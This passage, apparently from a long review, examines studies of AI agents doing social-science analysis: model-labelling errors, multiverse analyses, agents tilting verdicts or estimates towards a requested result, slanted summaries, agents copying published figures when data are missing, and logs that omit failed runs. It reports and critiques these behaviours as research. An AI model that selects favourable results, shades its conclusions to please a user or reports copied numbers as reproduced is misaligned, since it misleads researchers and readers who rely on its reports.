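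Suppose two political parties each give 1,000 speeches, and 20 per cent of each party's speeches are about the economy. A model labels all of these correctly, but it also mislabels as economic 5 per cent of the first party's other speeches and 10 per cent of the second's, whose speakers often talk about "investing" in families. The model's labels therefore put the economic share at 24 per cent for the first party and 28 per cent for the second. This difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but it comes entirely from the model's errors, even though the model labelled 94 per cent of the speeches correctly.

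Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 language models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about 31 per cent of hypotheses with the most capable models and about 50 per cent with the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The error rate was 5 per cent for detecting humour, but over 65 per cent for classifying ideology with some set-ups.

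Those figures apply to researchers who pick a reasonable set-up and accept its result. Someone who wants a particular answer can try many set-ups and report one that produces it. Among hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result in 94.4 per cent of cases. Among hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination failed to detect it in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3 per cent.

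Prompt choices accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in accidental errors, yet a few paraphrases, combined with a choice of models, were enough to produce almost any finding. These results are compatible because rewording a prompt changes the risk of error little on average, but each rewording gives a manipulator another chance to get the result they want.

The accidental error rates depend partly on which hypotheses were tested. They approached 70 per cent when the p-value was near 0.05, where a few different labels can change the conclusion, so a set with fewer borderline cases would have produced lower rates. Human labels can also be wrong. Better models made fewer errors, so models released since 2025 may well do better, although all 18 models tested made some.

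Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10 per cent of tests of true null hypotheses were significant, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when Baumann and colleagues mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, about 20 per cent of conclusions were wrong.

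Some researchers have language models answer survey questions in place of people. Crainic, Yee and Koh point out in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* that the results depend on choices that researchers usually don't disclose, including the model, the persona it adopts, the framing and the number of examples in the prompt. They propose listing the defensible prompts and showing the results across them.

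### Reporting every run

The ease of running many analyses with AI would be an advantage if researchers published them all. If the tutoring report had shown all eight models, a reader would have seen that p = 0.03 was one result among several and could have asked about the others. Bertran and colleagues argue that AI-generated analyses should come with this kind of display and the exact prompts.

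The spread of estimates across runs can also show a researcher whether the choices left out of a written specification affect the result. In one test, agents worked from the specification of one human team in the red-card study and made their own choices where it left something open. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unwritten choices had hardly mattered. If the estimates had varied widely, comparing the runs would have shown which choices the specification needed to include.

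In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and report all the results. Such analyses are rare because they take so much work. According to Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, human teams in one large project spent an average of 13 working days reproducing a single article and checking its robustness, even with the original data and code. Gao and Xiao used agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to examine 324 finance papers, with 62,409 specifications in all. The papers reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in trading rules, that affect some firms and not others. One agent fixed each paper's list of options before any agent estimated the alternatives, so the results could not influence the list.

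On average, 25 per cent of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction with p below 0.10, and 68 per cent gave the published direction at any p-value. If there were no effects and the data were new, the expected figures would be 5 and 50 per cent. But these specifications mostly use the same events and databases as the published results, so any luck that helped a paper get published would also raise its percentages.

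The results can also understate how robust the papers are. The agents found the original data for only 8 of the 324 papers and had to rebuild it for the rest. They reproduced 42 per cent of the main estimates. Where they succeeded, 41 per cent of specifications supported the claim on average, compared with 14 per cent where they failed. Errors in the rebuilt data may have caused some of those failures.

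Support for the reproduced claims fell as the analysis moved further from the authors' own. Their specification, with a standardised method for calculating p-values, supported the claim in 81 per cent of cases. Support fell to 64 per cent with one choice changed and to 47 per cent with three or more changed. In 16 per cent of all the papers that claimed an effect, a single choice largely decided the result.

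Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value, by contrast, describes how unusual a result would be if the analysis stayed the same and the data varied. They estimate the m-value by having agents carry out many analyses and log them all. When they applied it to the human teams' immigration study, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5 per cent of plausible analyses, and 1.8 per cent were among the most extreme 1 per cent.

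This may mean that some teams selected striking results, but the comparison is valid only if the agents cover the same range of analyses as people would. Bertran and colleagues warn that agents may favour certain conventions and share blind spots. If this makes their range too narrow, an ordinary human analysis can look extreme.

Reporting every analysis can also cause problems. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large number of alternative analyses, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that researchers could pick the result they want from an AI-generated multiverse. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises the question of what a reader should conclude from a multiverse. If 25 per cent of the specifications support a claim, that does not mean the claim has a 25 per cent chance of being true, since adding ten weak specifications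 would lower the share without changing the evidence.

The set of analyses can also mix answers to different questions. In Gao and Xiao's study, the definition of the outcome was most often the choice that affected support the most. Changing the outcome changes the estimand, so some of the apparent fragility may come from specifications that measure something the authors never asked about. The tutoring researcher would learn little from averaging four estimates of the effect of offering tutoring with four of the effect of attending it. A better report would mark the planned test, group the other runs by estimand and show them all.

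Gao and Xiao don't think a credible study has to hold up in every defensible specification, because a true effect can lose significance when a specification adds noise. They worry that if referees demand this, authors will report only the checks that their results pass. In 42 per cent of cases, the 324 papers did not mention the choices that the agents judged most threatening to the papers' claims.

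## Conclusions that the estimates do not support

Even a report that shows every specification has to include an overall conclusion. Suppose the tutoring agent prints all eight of its models. Two show a significant gain, five show a gain that isn't significant, and one shows a small loss. The agent could conclude from these results that the programme raised scores, or that the evidence is lacking. The figures would be correct in either report, so checking it against the execution log would find no errors.

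In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues examined estimates and verdicts separately. They had Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT 5.5) each test the immigration hypothesis that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. Each agent did the analysis 20 times under each of three prompts, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs.

Every run began with a written plan covering six areas of policy, such as jobs, housing and health care. The agent then had to carry out the plan "exactly as written", document any deviations, and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable. The instructions included the line "Do not tune results". They also mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have nudged the agents towards "lack of support".

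### Planned and executed models

The agents planned larger analyses than a random sample of 20 human teams did, and Claude Code then ran far more models than it had planned.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models implied by the plan (average) | 9.8 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Models run (average) | 17.1 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Models run (range) | 1 to 54 | 14 to 107 | 2 to 58 |
| Published ratio of run to planned | 1.8 | 2.6 | About 1.0 |

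(The human averages in the table give a ratio of 1.7, slightly below the published one.)

The ratio of 2.6 probably exaggerates how far Claude Code departed from its plans. The researchers calculated the planned number of models by multiplying the number of outcomes in a plan by the number of immigration measures. This leaves out robustness checks, and 90 per cent of Claude Code's plans proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time. With 20 countries, that check alone adds 20 models. Many of the extra models may therefore have been in the plans.

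Codex's average ratio of 1.0 is misleading in the other direction, because an average of 1.0 can result even when many runs depart from their plans. All of Codex's plans implied at least 14 models, but three runs produced only two estimates each, and others produced well over the number planned.

Both agents also drew on a narrower range of countries. The human teams included at least three Eastern European countries in 28 per cent of their models, compared with 9 per cent for Claude Code and 4 per cent for Codex. The task called for "advanced welfare-state democracies", so the agents may simply have read that phrase strictly.

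A second sign of narrowing, the reuse of the 2014 article's 13 countries, is weaker. Half of Claude Code's runs used those countries at least once, compared with 30 per cent of Codex's runs and 25 per cent of the human teams. But a run with 50 models has many chances to use a given sample once, and only 7 per cent of Claude Code's models used this one, compared with 16 per cent of the human teams' models. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, counted mentions in the plans instead and reported 80 per cent for Claude Code and 45 per cent for Codex.

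### A stated belief and an instruction to select

The default prompt set out the task and nothing more. A second prompt added that the agent was a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies" and favours tougher immigration laws. A third told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". (The methods section describes this third prompt as an instruction to audit the 2014 article's null result, so its full wording is uncertain.)

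| Agent and prompt | Runs with a verdict of support, out of 20 | Estimates significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | 2 | 18.7 |
| Claude Code, stated belief | 5 | 18.6 |
| Claude Code, instruction to select | 18 | 26.0 |
| Codex, default | 3 | 23.4 |
| Codex, stated belief | 4 | 26.5 |
| Codex, instruction to select | 5 | 24.7 |

The stated belief had little effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The belief seemed to change how the agents worked, as Claude Code included more countries and Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years, although no single change was large enough to rule out chance. Miao and colleagues'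 agents, by contrast, shifted their estimates to match a belief.

The instruction to select raised Claude Code's count of supporting verdicts from 2 to 18. Its share of significant negative estimates rose by about seven percentage points, with overlapping margins of error. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest shift in the estimates, but they show no shift nearly as large as the change in the verdicts.

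Claude Code didn't need new estimates to change its conclusion. A default run contained 53 models on average, and just under a fifth of the estimates were significant in the predicted direction, or roughly ten per run. An agent can draw a supportive conclusion from those ten alone, and the spread of all its estimates will be the same whichever ones it uses.

Codex's verdicts barely changed, but its estimates may have shifted slightly. The share of estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, which is odd because an agent steered towards the hypothesis would also produce fewer contrary results. The margins of error overlap here too, so the drop could be due to chance.

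### What a missing decision rule allows

Suppose an agent has estimated the effect of immigration on support for each of the six policies. The figures here are invented.

| Policy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.030 | 0.02 |
| Housing | −0.026 | 0.04 |
| Unemployment benefits | −0.015 | 0.24 |
| Reducing income differences | −0.012 | 0.35 |
| Pensions | −0.004 | 0.75 |
| Health care | 0.003 | 0.81 |

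If the plan defined support as at least four of the six coefficients being negative and significant, the data do not support the hypothesis, because only two coefficients qualify. Without that rule, the agent can accurately report that five of the six coefficients point in the predicted direction and two are significant, and conclude that the data support the hypothesis. It can just as accurately report that four of the six are not significantly different from zero, and conclude that the data do not support it.

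Chance alone would meet some of these standards far more often than others. If immigration had no effect and the six outcomes were independent, four or more significant negative coefficients would turn up about six times in a million, while five or more negative coefficients, significant or not, would turn up 11 per cent of the time. Real answers from the same respondents are correlated, so the strict rule is less extreme in practice, but it would still miss many modest effects. A researcher could sensibly choose a more lenient rule, provided the choice is made before seeing which standards the results meet.

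Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict mainly to missing rules. Under the instruction to select, 12 of its 20 plans contained no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. Plans that required a certain number of significant outcomes fell from six to two. Only three runs loosened a standard. One treated p = 0.10 as good enough. Another introduced a new rule after the fact, on the grounds that 16 of 18 estimates had the predicted sign, but the estimates reused the same data and so tended to share a sign.

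The published counts of plans with a rule are slightly inconsistent. For Claude Code's default plans, the count is 12 of 20 in one passage but 11 in another passage and in the figure. For the plans written under the stated belief, it is 11 in the text and 9 in the figure. For the plans written under the instruction to select, it is 8 throughout. These discrepancies are too small to change the argument.

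But the argument has a larger gap. Nine default plans also lacked a rule, and only two of those runs ended in support. At that rate, 12 plans without a rule would produce about three supporting verdicts. Claude Code produced 18 supporting verdicts, at most 12 of them from runs without a rule. At least six of the eight runs with a rule must therefore also have ended in support, yet only three runs are recorded as loosening a rule.

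A better clue may be how often the agent's conclusion quoted a rule from its plan. Ten conclusions did by default, but only two did under the instruction to select, so at least six of the eight plans with a rule under that instruction led to a conclusion that didn't quote it. Some of these rules may have been easy to meet, and in other runs the agent may have ignored its own rule. The published counts don't show how many runs were of each kind.

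Codex's results are further evidence that a missing rule doesn't by itself produce a supporting verdict. None of its 20 default plans had a rule, yet only three runs ended in support. Under the instruction to select, three of its plans contained a rule, but the number of runs using "either/or" standards also rose from one to five. These standards count a significant negative coefficient on either of two immigration measures as support. This creates two opportunities for a chance result to count as support instead of one, even though the significance threshold stays the same.

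Long plans can also omit a rule for what would count as support. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's default plans had a median length of 1,090 words, compared with 151 for the human teams. The agent's plans listed estimators, robustness checks and countries in detail, but nearly half did not state such a rule.

An agent can also write a weaker rule in advance. In one run under the stated belief, Claude Code's plan required a significant effect on a combined scale and four outcomes with the predicted sign. The corresponding default plan required four individually significant outcomes and three successful sensitivity checks out of ten. The run reported support at p = 0.050 exactly. Because it followed its plan, a reader would have to examine the rule itself to see how weak it was.

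### Obeying an instruction to select

Claude Code did roughly what the third prompt told it to do, so it is hard to accuse it of disobeying the researcher. But the researcher had also asked it not to tune results and to follow its plan. An agent given conflicting instructions like these has to break one of them, and it should at least point out the conflict.

The case that it was unfaithful to the question is much stronger. Picking out supportive results, like searching for a favourable seven-day period at Meta, answers a different question from the stated one. A verdict of support that would have been the same whatever the data showed tests nothing, so it departs from the stated question even though the researcher requested it.

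The selection most harms readers, who never agreed to it and will assume from the word "support" that the agent could have reached the other verdict. Most of this harm would be removed if the conclusion stated that the agent had looked for favourable results and picked these out of 50, because readers could then discount them accordingly.

Someone preparing for a debate or anticipating a critic may have good reason to want the best case for one side. An agent can provide it without misleading anyone by first reporting the verdict under the planned rule, then presenting the most favourable specification under its own heading.

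### Describing a fixed set of results

Claude Code chose its own models, so its conclusions could draw on whatever it had decided to run. In September 2026, Balani and Panda tested a model that had only a fixed summary of results to describe. Each summary covered an invented experiment with a treatment and a control condition, and there were four of them:

- **Clear effect:** a score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 under treatment, and the effect remained after adjustment for the length of the responses.
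- **Confounded effect:** the two conditions differed, but the length of the responses explained the difference.
- **Informative null:** with 120 observations, the interval for one measure ran from −0.006 to 0.004, so any effect on it was tiny.
- **Underpowered null:** with 24 observations, the interval ran from −0.171 to 0.024, so the study could not tell a real effect from none.

The model received each summary with one of four prompts: a request for a neutral description, an honest assessment, the harshest possible criticism or the most persuasive positive case. No prompt included an instruction to state anything false. The model wrote 30 responses for each combination of summary and prompt. A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation and marked whether the conclusion was wrong. It separately marked whether the tone was more positive or negative than a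 neutral restatement.

The table gives the percentage of responses with each fault under the two one-sided prompts.

| Results supplied | Criticise: wrong conclusion | Criticise: slanted tone | Persuade: wrong conclusion | Persuade: slanted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 97 | 100 | 3 | 47 |
| Confounded effect | 0 | 83 | 0 | 13 |
| Informative null | 7 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Underpowered null | 70 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

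Under the neutral and honest prompts, no combination had more than 13 per cent wrong conclusions or 10 per cent slanted tone.

When the effect was real and the prompt asked for harsh criticism, the model dismissed the effect in 29 of 30 responses. It cited the sample size, for example, or suggested that the effects were suspiciously uniform. This error is the opposite of flattering the researcher, which is the more common worry, and it matters to anyone who asks an AI to review work harshly.

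The 100 per cent figure does not show that the responses were written to please the researcher. The prompt asked for a positive case, but most responses correctly made no claim of a positive effect. Their error was to describe the result as a clean null, which 24 observations can't establish. The figure also depends on where the judge draws the line between "no evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect".

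Balani and Panda write that these two combinations account for nearly all the wrong conclusions, but their percentages imply 59 out of 88. Another 21 came from harsh criticism of the underpowered study.

They also conclude that a confound in the data protects against both kinds of distortion. For conclusions, only the persuasive prompt could test this, because harsh criticism of a confounded result is correct. The model kept its conclusion in all 30 responses to that prompt. However, its tone still became harsher in 83 per cent of responses to the critical prompt.

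The tone figures need some care because the judge was supposed to mark slanted tone only when the conclusion was essentially right, yet under the critical prompt it marked both a wrong conclusion and a slanted tone in nearly every response to the clear effect. The informative null provides cleaner evidence. Under the persuasive prompt, none of the 30 conclusions was wrong, but 27 had a slanted tone. The model was following its instruction to be "highly persuasive", but a hurried reader could come away believing in an effect that the text never claims.

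Claude Code did something similar in one of its runs under the stated belief. It wrote in its plan that it expected support. The results did not meet its rule for support, and its formal verdict said so, but Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that its conclusion also stressed that 16 of 20 estimates were negative, a slant that counting verdicts would miss.

Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested, and they don't report checking the judge against human readers, so their rates are hard to apply to any particular system. Still, a difference between 0 and 97 per cent on identical data is too large for careless judging to explain.

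### A merger with a known effect

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social policy, so a shift in an estimate of it could be towards the truth or away from it. Allen and Peterson avoided this problem in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (February 2026) by simulating prices from 50 hospitals over 60 months, with 18 of the hospitals merging from the third year on. They built in eventual price rises of about 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 per cent in maternity and 7 per cent in emergency care, and none in three other departments.

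The average effect across the six departments by the end was therefore 25 / 6, or about 4.17 per cent. A sound analysis could also give a lower figure, because the rises came in gradually and an average over the whole period after the merger includes months with little effect. Two standard methods of calculating that average gave 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. The models could reach different answers partly because the question did not specify which average to estimate.

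The researchers tested 14 models that could run code: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google; and Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast from xAI. One prompt read "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the other two, the user wanted to show either that hospitals did raise prices or that they did not. Each model answered each prompt 30 times (15 for the Gemini models, because of the cost). A second round used the same data relabelled as shop revenues, bringing the total to 2,160 responses.

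Here the reported effects themselves changed with the result the researcher wanted. When the researcher wanted to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than under the neutral prompt. When the researcher wanted an increase, the best-performing models generally reported larger effects. The shop version gave the same overall pattern.

Allen and Peterson call accuracy under the neutral prompt "intelligence". They measure "integrity" by how much of the estimate remains when the researcher hopes for no effect. If a model's estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.5 per cent, for instance, a quarter of it remains. The most accurate models' estimates tended to shrink by the largest proportion, and newer models were on the whole more accurate and easier to sway. The proposed explanation is that a more capable analyst can find more defensible ways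 to do the analysis and is better at inferring what the researcher wants.

That is plausible, but the integrity measure scores weak models too highly. A model that makes the same crude comparison every time, and so gives the same wrong answer to every prompt, gets a perfect score. The pattern is also based on only 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, from four companies, and the researchers say only that it holds "often".

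A more serious problem is how the researchers turned responses into numbers. GPT-5.2 read each response and extracted the effect, and the researchers then counted any conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model estimated a 1.8 per cent rise, found that it wasn't significant and concluded that prices did not rise, the researchers would record 0 instead of 1.8. Some of the apparent changes in the estimates may therefore be changes only in the models' conclusions. This probably does not explain all of the changes, since the researchers also found that the prompts sometimes changed the choice of method.

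### Where the three studies disagree

The studies disagree most clearly about whether pressure changes the estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues found large changes in Claude Code's verdicts but little change in its estimates, while Allen and Peterson found changes in the estimates. Counting "no effect" as zero accounts for some of the difference. The studies also used different numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues took all the estimates in a run, often dozens, while Allen and Peterson took the single overall effect that a response reported. If Claude Code had presented only its preferred estimate, and the researchers had recorded only that one, its estimates would probably have appeared to change too.

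The three studies' findings on wording are more consistent than they first seem, because in all three the large distortions followed a request for a particular kind of answer. Claude Code hardly reacted when told of a belief but reacted strongly when asked for supportive results. The mild-looking hospital prompts also contained a request for a result, since "I want to show" was followed by "use the attached dataset to show this effect". Balani and Panda got few wrong conclusions until they asked for one-sided ones.

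The two papers differ on whether such a request produces false support. Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, whereas the model that described fixed results almost never claimed an effect that wasn't there. The most likely reason is that Claude Code had dozens of estimates to choose from and had to give a one-word verdict, while the other model had a single summary with p-values and a robustness check, and could qualify its answer with no length limit.

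The results from Codex also don't fit the idea that more capable models are easier to sway. GPT-5.2 was swayed in the hospital study, but Codex with the newer GPT 5.5 reached nearly the same verdicts whatever the prompt, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 complied with the request almost every time. The tasks and prompts were too different to show whether OpenAI's models became more resistant between GPT-5.2 and GPT 5.5. But two leading agents released within months of each other responded to the same sentence in opposite ways, so a researcher can't predict an agent's response from its general ability.

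## Missing records of what was done

Since a researcher can't predict how an agent will respond to an instruction, someone has to check afterwards what it did. The tutoring report gives a checker little evidence of this, because it contains only one estimate, one p-value and an explanation, all consistent with one another.

### What a checker needs

| Record | Departures it can expose |
|---|---|
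| The question in the researcher's own words | A different estimand, such as the effect on pupils who attended |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | A request for a particular answer |
| Model, version, settings and software | A model or setting chosen because it gave the wanted result |
| Data files available and data files opened | Unused years of data, or a number copied from a published paper |
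| Exclusions, with the number of records left after each | Lost records, such as the 184 eyes |
| Every specification run, with its result | One model presented out of eight |
| The code behind each reported number | An added variable, a wrong inequality or a different test |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Reruns until a result looked right, or a repair that changed the method |
| The dated plan, and each change with its date and reason | A decision rule loosened after the results came in |

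A checker can find some departures only by comparing two of these records. For example, the code for the attenders' analysis may look correct until someone reads it alongside the question.

Most of the records take little effort to keep, because the software that runs an agent can save every prompt, command and output automatically. A log written by the agent itself is a weaker substitute, because an agent that hasn't noticed it typed the wrong inequality can't list it as an error. It may also leave things out. In the eye study, one report gave results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Reasons for changes are also more useful when dated. An agent can always write a sensible justification for dropping three years of pupils, but a reader should trust it more if the agent wrote it before seeing those years' results.

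*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, concludes that none of the reporting guidelines it compares fully covers execution traces, the tools an agent had, the actions it had permission to take, or its memory. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, proposes a framework for disclosing the use of AI.

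*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several said they check AI-generated answers against the original publications. Ai2 adds that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it accessed. All three correspond to records in the table, though 17 people from an existing network are too few to show how common these needs are.

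Ai2 groups the interviewees' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, and these can also conflict. Publishing a complete execution log would improve transparency, but it would breach privacy if the agent had printed rows of patient data. A researcher could instead publish the code, the record counts and the list of specifications, and show the full log only to checkers with permission to see the data.

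### Recomputing 180 findings without the code

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of what was done matters by withholding it from an AI agent. They registered their plan in June 2026, then used 180 studies from psychology, economics and political science. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, received each study's data, a short claim in plain language, and either the full paper, the paper without its methods section, or only the abstract. It never saw the original code. They told it to commit to one reasonable analysis of the claim and to compute its own statistics instead of copying the published ones.

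The agent analysed each study five times under each condition. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and compared the average with the published effect.

| Information given to the agent | Studies within 0.05 of the published effect (%) | Studies within 0.20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24 | 50 |
| Paper without its methods section | 24 | 52 |
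| Abstract only | 22 | 46 |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. (The figures for the full paper leave out 11 studies for which no run produced a usable effect size.)

This doesn't make methods sections useless, because the agent's task was to test the claim in a reasonable way, not necessarily the original way. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that further detail has little influence once the model has found one plausible way to connect the claim to the data. An agent given a detailed description of a method can therefore still do roughly what it would have done with the abstract alone, so a reader can't infer what it did from the description it received. Code is much better evidence of what was done. The agents that reproduced the 2014 immigration article had to guess several choices about the sample, but matched every coefficient once they had the original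 code.

Having the original data also seems to matter more than having the methods section. The agent's estimate was within 0.05 of the published effect for 40 per cent of a group of 82 studies, most of which came with their original data. Based on the published percentages, it came that close for only about 7 of the other 87 studies, or 8 per cent. More of those 87 came with data that other researchers had collected later to repeat the study, and new participants can produce a different effect even when the code is perfect. The two groups probably differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

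With the full paper, the agent reached the published conclusion in 80 per cent of studies, far more often than it recovered the published effect. A checker who compared only conclusions would have passed many analyses whose estimates were quite different from the published ones. The agent also knew from the claim which direction to expect. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did slightly better on effect sizes (34 and 31 per cent within 0.05) and about the same on conclusions.

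An estimate can also agree with the paper without being accurate. For the 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, the agent's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues think the agent may have stayed closer to the original analysis, while the human analysts were free to pursue their own.

In nine runs, the effect came out at about 40,000 standard deviations because the agent had run a rank-based test with a sample size of five and entered the resulting statistic, W = 15, as a z-score. The researchers found the error because they had decided in advance to inspect any effect larger than 10. They could trace it because each run had saved the type of statistic, its value and the sample size. A similar mix-up that produced an effect of 0.4 would have gone unnoticed.

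### Ten results with no data behind them

An agent can also return the published number without reproducing anything. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In most tasks, the agent must report a specific result, such as a coefficient or the largest effect in a figure. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept the results that matched the published ones every time. They also kept ten results that nobody could reproduce because the data were missing. For example, the shared data for one survey paper included the German sample but not the American one. When asked what proportion of the American respondents had cheated on the survey, an agent should have answered "No Data", an option offered in the task.

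Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) attempted the tasks with the code and data alone, then with the original paper as well. In a third condition, they had the paper and a confirmatory prompt with instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align" with the paper. The prompt described the job as a way of reporting uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

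| Condition | All tasks: Claude Code | All tasks: Codex | Missing data: Claude Code | Missing data: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4 | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |
| With the paper | 94.5 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| With the paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 60.0 |

Access to the paper slightly raised the agents' overall accuracy, but on the ten tasks with missing data they tended to take the answer from its text. A copied answer can match the published figure exactly, so a reader who saw only the answers would count it as a successful reproduction. The code and the list of data files would reveal the copying, because no code could have calculated the proportion without data on the American respondents, which none of the files contained.

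The confirmatory prompt explains Codex's low score in the last row, but not Claude Code's. Among runs that included the paper, Codex scored 90 per cent without the prompt and 60 per cent with it. Claude Code scored slightly higher with the prompt, but each percentage for the missing-data tasks represents 30 attempts, so the difference is only two attempts and could easily be chance. Claude Code's score fell when the published answer was available, which made little difference to Codex until the prompt asked it to match the paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* attributes both low scores to the prompt, but it compares Claude Code's 70 per cent with the 100 per cent from runs without the paper.

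Agents may also use titles and authors' names to recall or look up a paper's results. On the social science part of an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both got every task right when the files identified the papers. After the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code got 88.9 per cent right and Codex 76.5 per cent. Removing the details may also have broken some scripts, since the share of tasks Codex left unanswered rose from zero to 16.7 per cent.

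Readers also need the prompt because changing it can change the results. Codex got 47.2 per cent of the SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks right with the prompt written for Claude Code, and reached 62.1 per cent only after the researchers added advice on repairing scripts. Many scripts needed repair because they pointed to folders on the author's own computer, relied on packages that weren't installed or called functions that newer software had dropped. Codex still produced no answer for 17.8 per cent of tasks, while Claude Code got every script to run.

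A repair can change the analysis, so the reader also needs a list of repairs. Codex, for instance, had instructions to convert scripts written for the statistics program Stata into R, whose commands may have different default settings. The same code can also give different results from one run to the next. The researchers dropped one task because three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. The results presumably varied because the script used random numbers without fixing their starting point.

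### Plans written to a checklist

Checklists are a common remedy for incomplete reporting. STROBE is a checklist for observational studies in epidemiology, which follow people without assigning them to treatments. *The STROBE reporting checklist*, from the EQUATOR Network, is a form authors can use to show that a manuscript follows STROBE, though it advises them to start using the guideline early in the research.

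Xue (2026), in *Agentic T-STROBE*, takes that advice further by making the checklist a constraint on the agents that plan and run a study. The agents' protocols scored 98.3 per cent of the maximum for completeness, compared with 68.3 per cent for 300 peer-reviewed studies and 63.1 per cent for work by people and AI without the constraints. The protocols' average scores ranged from 97.2 to 99.4 per cent across four underlying models.

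The comparison with published studies is uneven because a protocol written to satisfy a checklist should score well for completeness, while finished research had to fit into a journal article. The comparison with unconstrained AI work is more informative because AI was involved on both sides. That comparison and the similar scores across models support Xue's view that the constraints contribute more than the choice of model.

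The abstract of *Agentic T-STROBE* does not state who assigned the scores, which affects how convincing they are. A 30-point gap would be hard to dismiss if independent reviewers scored the documents without knowing where each came from. If a language model did the scoring, the result would be close to circular, because one model's output would earn points from another for including the expected headings and phrases. A model can also check that a plan has a paragraph on missing data much more easily than it can judge whether the method suits those data.

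Even perfect scoring would measure only the plan, not the code. The tutoring plan could score 100 per cent, and code that used ">" instead of "≥" would still drop every pupil who scored zero. Similarly, some of the code in the eye study included the injection count, which the plan had ruled out.

Xue reports separately that the agent running the statistics achieved over 92 per cent "fidelity". If that means the share of planned steps carried out correctly, a plan with 30 steps could have up to two wrong, and the percentage doesn't show whether the errors are in the colours of a chart or in the exclusions. A checklist gives more protection if it includes output printed by the code itself, such as the number of records left after each exclusion and the variables in the fitted model, because a reader can compare these with the plan.

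### A paper that lists its own deviations

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) lists changes from a plan in unusual detail. The study tested whether profiles, which are long instructions describing a profession such as bioinformatics, help an AI model answer scientific questions. It found no consistent benefit, although Kassis works at K-Dense, the company that publishes the profiles. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower with a matching profile than with a one-line prompt across nine sets of questions, and 10 points lower on 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools.

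An appendix lists seven main deviations from the plan, and Kassis calculated how much several of them mattered. Correcting two errors in the marking of the bioinformatics answers changed the gap from 9.4 to 10.0 points. Nineteen jobs on those problems had hung and been relaunched, and Kassis had not kept the results of the interrupted attempts. Counting all 19 as failures left the gap at 10.0 points. It is reasonable to conclude that neither the corrections nor the relaunches produced the gap.

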